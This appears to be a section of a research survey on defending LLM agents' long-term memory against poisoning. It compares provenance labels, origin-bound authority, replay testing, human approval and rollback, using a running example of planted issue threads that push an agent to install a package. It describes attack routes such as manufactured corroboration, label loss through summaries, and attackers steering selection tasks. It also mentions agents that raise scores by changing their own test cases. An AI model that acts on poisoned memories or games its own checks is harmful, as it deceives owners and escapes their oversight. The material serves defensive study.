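*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records how each memory was derived. Every entry has a digital signature that identifies its writer, and it also links to the earlier entries that the model had in its input. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much the earlier entry influenced the new one.

A trusted source has the label 0 and an external one has 3. A new entry gets

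label = highest label among earlier entries with *w* > *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold the operator sets. Adding trusted sources can't lower the label, since the rule takes the highest value, not the average. Before a sensitive action, the software checks the labels of the memories behind it.

MemLineage assumes an attacker who knows its whole design and controls outside content but can't steal signing keys or modify the agent's software. It stopped all three scripted attacks, while signatures alone stopped only the one whose entries lacked a recognised signature. Because the scripts fixed the attacker's and agent's behaviour, these tests show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex performed the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

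#### Keeping useful actions

Ouyang and Hou also tested 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information. A defence that blocked every sensitive action with untrusted text in its context completed none of them. MemLineage checked each argument separately, blocked the attacker's value in all 13 and still completed 9. For instance, if a planted note supplied the wrong payee and a trusted bill supplied the right one, MemLineage could replace the payee and continue. Such replacements require trusted sources that MemLineage can read and recognise, which the researchers supplied in their tests.

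#### When the label disappears

If no link exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. This can happen in three ways:

- **A missing link.** The agent writes a note without recording what it had read.
- **A weak link.** With a threshold of 0.3, an external source with a weight of 0.2 has no effect on the label.
- **A long chain of summaries.** If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 70% of the weight before it, the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label disappears at the fifth rewrite.

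Stricter settings close these gaps by making the software follow every link with a positive weight and refuse sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source. The second setting also blocked a reminder that the user had written directly.

Each note on the three issue threads would link to an external page, so a rule based on the notes would inherit the external label. The agent could still recall the rule, but couldn't use it to justify a sensitive action. As with the firewall, this defence wouldn't stop a rule that affects only ordinary work.

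### Origin-bound authority

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) addresses inflated evidence directly, calling it "manufactured corroboration". The paper describes three ways an attacker's text can gain undeserved authority: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants several items that agree.

Louck's defence labels each item by the channel it arrived through and passes the label to everything derived from it. If a trusted tool receives untrusted input, its output is untrusted too. A memory from outside can support a consequential action only if one of these holds:

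- At least two independent trusted sources support the same value, such as an internal registry and a bank's confirmation.
- The user authorises that exact action, with a token that works once and becomes invalid if the recipient or amount changes.

This defence gives untrusted items no votes, so three planted threads add nothing to the count. Two trusted sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and share no source of data.

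#### The machine-checked part

Louck modelled the design in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. Software checked all 3,270 states the model could reach and found no unauthorised action. Louck also checked by machine that no single step in a model of this size leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, but argued only by hand that this holds for a memory of any size.

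The proof assumes correct labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who compromises a channel the system trusts.

#### Results

Louck tested five approaches with eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The second column averages the three ways of gaining authority.

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with disguised origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% |
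| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session taint tracking | 84% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

The content-scoring defence accepted a value if any supporting memory looked harmless or if two memories agreed on it. An attacker could therefore defeat it with memories that agreed, as they could with a plain promotion threshold.

The lineage defence resisted planted agreement but failed when the agent summarised the text or a trusted tool repeated it. Louck based the defence on MemLineage but assumed that summarising breaks the link to the source. In MemLineage's simplest setting, the software links every retrieved entry at full weight, so that setting might have done better against summaries.

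The zeros for origin-bound authority mostly confirm that the software enforces its own rule, given labels that are correct by design. Louck's tests with compromised sources are more informative. When the rule required two sources, one compromised source never succeeded, but two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time. Two that shared an upstream provider also succeeded 67% of the time when the software simply counted sources, but never when it treated them as one.

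The defence also worked with Mem0, where attacks succeeded in half of the trials without it and in none of the trials with it. The defence kept its count of trusted sources in a separate record, so Mem0 couldn't change the count by merging or rewriting notes.

The defence doesn't stop untrusted memories from influencing what the agent tells the user. In the running example, the agent couldn't install the package without approval, but might still tell the owner that the project needs it.

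### Testing a rule before promoting it

A memory system can also test whether a rule helps. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents' skills. An agent attempts some training tasks, and a second model reads the results and proposes a few edits to the skill. The agent then attempts a separate set of selection tasks with the edited skill. SkillOpt keeps the edits only if the score is strictly higher than before.

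Repetition can influence which edits the second model proposes, but every edit must pass the same test to be accepted, however often the pattern behind it has appeared.

SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's average score across six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%, measured on a third set of tasks not used for selection. Other parts of the method also contributed to the gains, and the experiments included no attacker. Some other systems have no selection test. According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the skill library SkillX accepts changes without checking whether they improve performance.

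The software could test the claim from the three issue threads by rerunning 20 earlier tasks from the project with and without the proposed rule. If the rule breaks the build, the score falls and the rule fails the test. OEP's harmful lessons in mathematics would almost certainly fail too.

#### Luck

A useless rule can pass by chance. If an agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at each of 20 tasks, independently each time, it has about a 43% chance of scoring strictly higher with a rule that has no effect than without it. An attacker who keeps proposing variants increases the chance that at least one will pass.

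*SAGE* (2026) proposes comparing results task by task and accepting an edit only if the improvement passes a statistical test. For example, if a rule changes the outcome of five tasks and improves all five, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 32. Improving three and worsening two would be almost no evidence that the rule helps. The test would also reject some rules that help only slightly or rarely.

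#### Who chooses the tasks?

The test is unreliable if an attacker can influence the tasks. Suppose 17 of the 20 tasks come from the project's maintainers and three come from the attacker's threads, where success means doing what the thread asks. The agent completes 14 of the maintainers' tasks without the rule and 13 with it, but completes the attacker's three tasks only with the rule. The rule passes because it raises the total from 14 to 16, even though the agent completes one fewer of the maintainers' tasks.

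This could easily happen to an agent that tests rules on its own history. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* used a version of SkillOpt that drew its selection cases from the agent's training experience. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which an agent that both writes skills and chooses the test cases can raise its score by changing the cases. For agent memory, the owner could choose the tasks, or the software could use only changes the maintainers have accepted.

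Even well-chosen tasks reveal only the effects that are scored. A rule that makes an agent send a copy of each log file to a stranger might not affect any build. By default, SkillOpt also tests up to four edits together, so a harmful edit that doesn't affect the score could pass alongside three useful ones. Testing each edit separately would prevent this but require up to four times as many tests.

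Many personal agents also lack enough tasks to test a rule on. SkillOpt used 140 automatically scored selection tasks for its household benchmark. A rule about how someone likes their emails written has no comparable set of tasks.

### Asking a person

A person can judge rules that no automatic test covers, such as where the agent should send log files, but their judgment depends on what they are shown. "Three reports say the project needs this package" sounds convincing. If the message adds that the reports came from accounts with no accepted changes, the owner is more likely to check the claim by opening the threads, asking a maintainer or trying the build without the package.

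Approval works less well when people see too many requests. Suppose an agent proposes ten rules a week and one in 500 is planted. The owner would see a planted rule about once a year, after approving hundreds of good ones, and could easily approve it out of habit. Xu and colleagues list this approval fatigue among the effects they didn't measure.

OpenClaw's nightly job promotes rules into memory without asking the owner. It writes a short summary of each change to a file named DREAMS.md, where the owner can review it afterwards. This takes less of the owner's time than approving each change first, but the agent may follow a bad rule before anyone reads the summary.

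### Expiry and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a bad rule lasts, provided that the wrong evidence can't renew it. If the rule from the issue threads expired after 30 days, the attacker could post again. Renewing rules whenever the agent used them would be worse, because a bad rule would last as long as the agent kept following it. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping memories according to how often or recently the agent uses them can preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones. Requiring a rule to pass its test again before renewal would be safer.

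Rollback removes a bad rule once someone finds it. OpenClaw saves the previous MEMORY.md before each accepted rewrite, so the owner can restore it. Restoring an old copy also removes everything useful the agent has learned since.

OpenClaw's more selective forget command removes memories that the software can trace to chosen sessions, including search data and backups, and stops automatic jobs from reading those sessions into memory again. This works because entries keep a record of their original sessions when consolidation merges them. The developers warn that direct edits, untracked paraphrases, original transcripts and exported copies need separate review.

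Untracked paraphrases can be a serious problem. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent repeatedly learned new skills from old ones. Deleting the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. In the running example, a full clean-up would cover the rule, the notes from the three threads and any later lessons based on them. The owner would also have to find and reverse changes the agent made to the project while following the rule.

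### One vote per origin

A system that still wants to count reports can allow each origin only one vote, using links like MemLineage's to trace notes back to their sources. The result depends on what counts as an origin:

| Each vote belongs to | Votes for the attacker's three threads | Votes for three honest strangers' threads |
|---|---|---|
| A thread | 3 | 3 |
| An account | 3 | 3 |
| A website | 1 | 1 |
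| A trusted source | 0 | 0 |

Limiting each website to one vote would stop the attacker, but it would also treat everyone on a large code-hosting site as one source. Louck's rule counts only trusted sources, and it groups together those that share an administrator or data source. In every row of the table, the attacker and the honest strangers get the same number of votes, so no definition of origin can distinguish them without other evidence.

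### The loss of useful lessons

The main objection to these defences is that agents need to learn from strangers. Much of what a coding agent can usefully learn about a library comes from documentation, bug reports and other people's answers. The table shows what would happen if the claim in the three issue threads were true and the people who posted it were honest.

| Defence | What happens to a true claim from three strangers |
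|---|---|
| OpenClaw's source rule | It stays searchable but can't be promoted automatically |
| Memory firewall | The agent can recall it, but needs the owner's confirmation to install the package |
| MemLineage | The agent can recall it, but can't install the package unless a trusted source supplies the name |
| Origin-bound authority | The agent needs two trusted sources or the owner's approval |
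| Replay testing | It becomes a rule if enough tasks improve with it |
| Human approval | It becomes a rule if the owner recognises that it is right |

The loss can be large. In Louck's experiments, removing the option to confirm outside information through trusted sources reduced task completion from 96% to 77%. An owner-only memory would also give up the gains from shared knowledge seen with PerMIT.

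Source rules keep a stranger's claim out of curated memory, but the agent can still search for it when needed, and OpenClaw labels the result as untrusted. The claim just isn't loaded in every session. Loading claims in every session is convenient, but it also makes curated memory attractive to an attacker. Losing it matters more for lessons the agent wouldn't search for, such as a warning about a command that silently deletes data.

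Another option is to make the restrictions depend on the possible harm, as the firewall does. A stranger's tip about which page to read needs few restrictions, while an instruction to install software needs many. This lets the agent keep many ordinary lessons, but someone has to classify the actions correctly, and several steps that look harmless can together cause serious harm. Xu and colleagues didn't fully test such chains.

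The agent could test a claim about how a project builds by running the trial build suggested earlier, in an isolated environment, and learn from its own result. But if the agent had read the threads earlier in the same turn, OpenClaw's September rule would currently mark the agent's report of the result as untrusted. Running the test in a sub-agent wouldn't help, since OpenClaw excludes sub-agent sessions from promotion. To allow this kind of learning, the software would have to run the test itself and record the outcome as a separate source, carrying over only the claim and none of the strangers' text.
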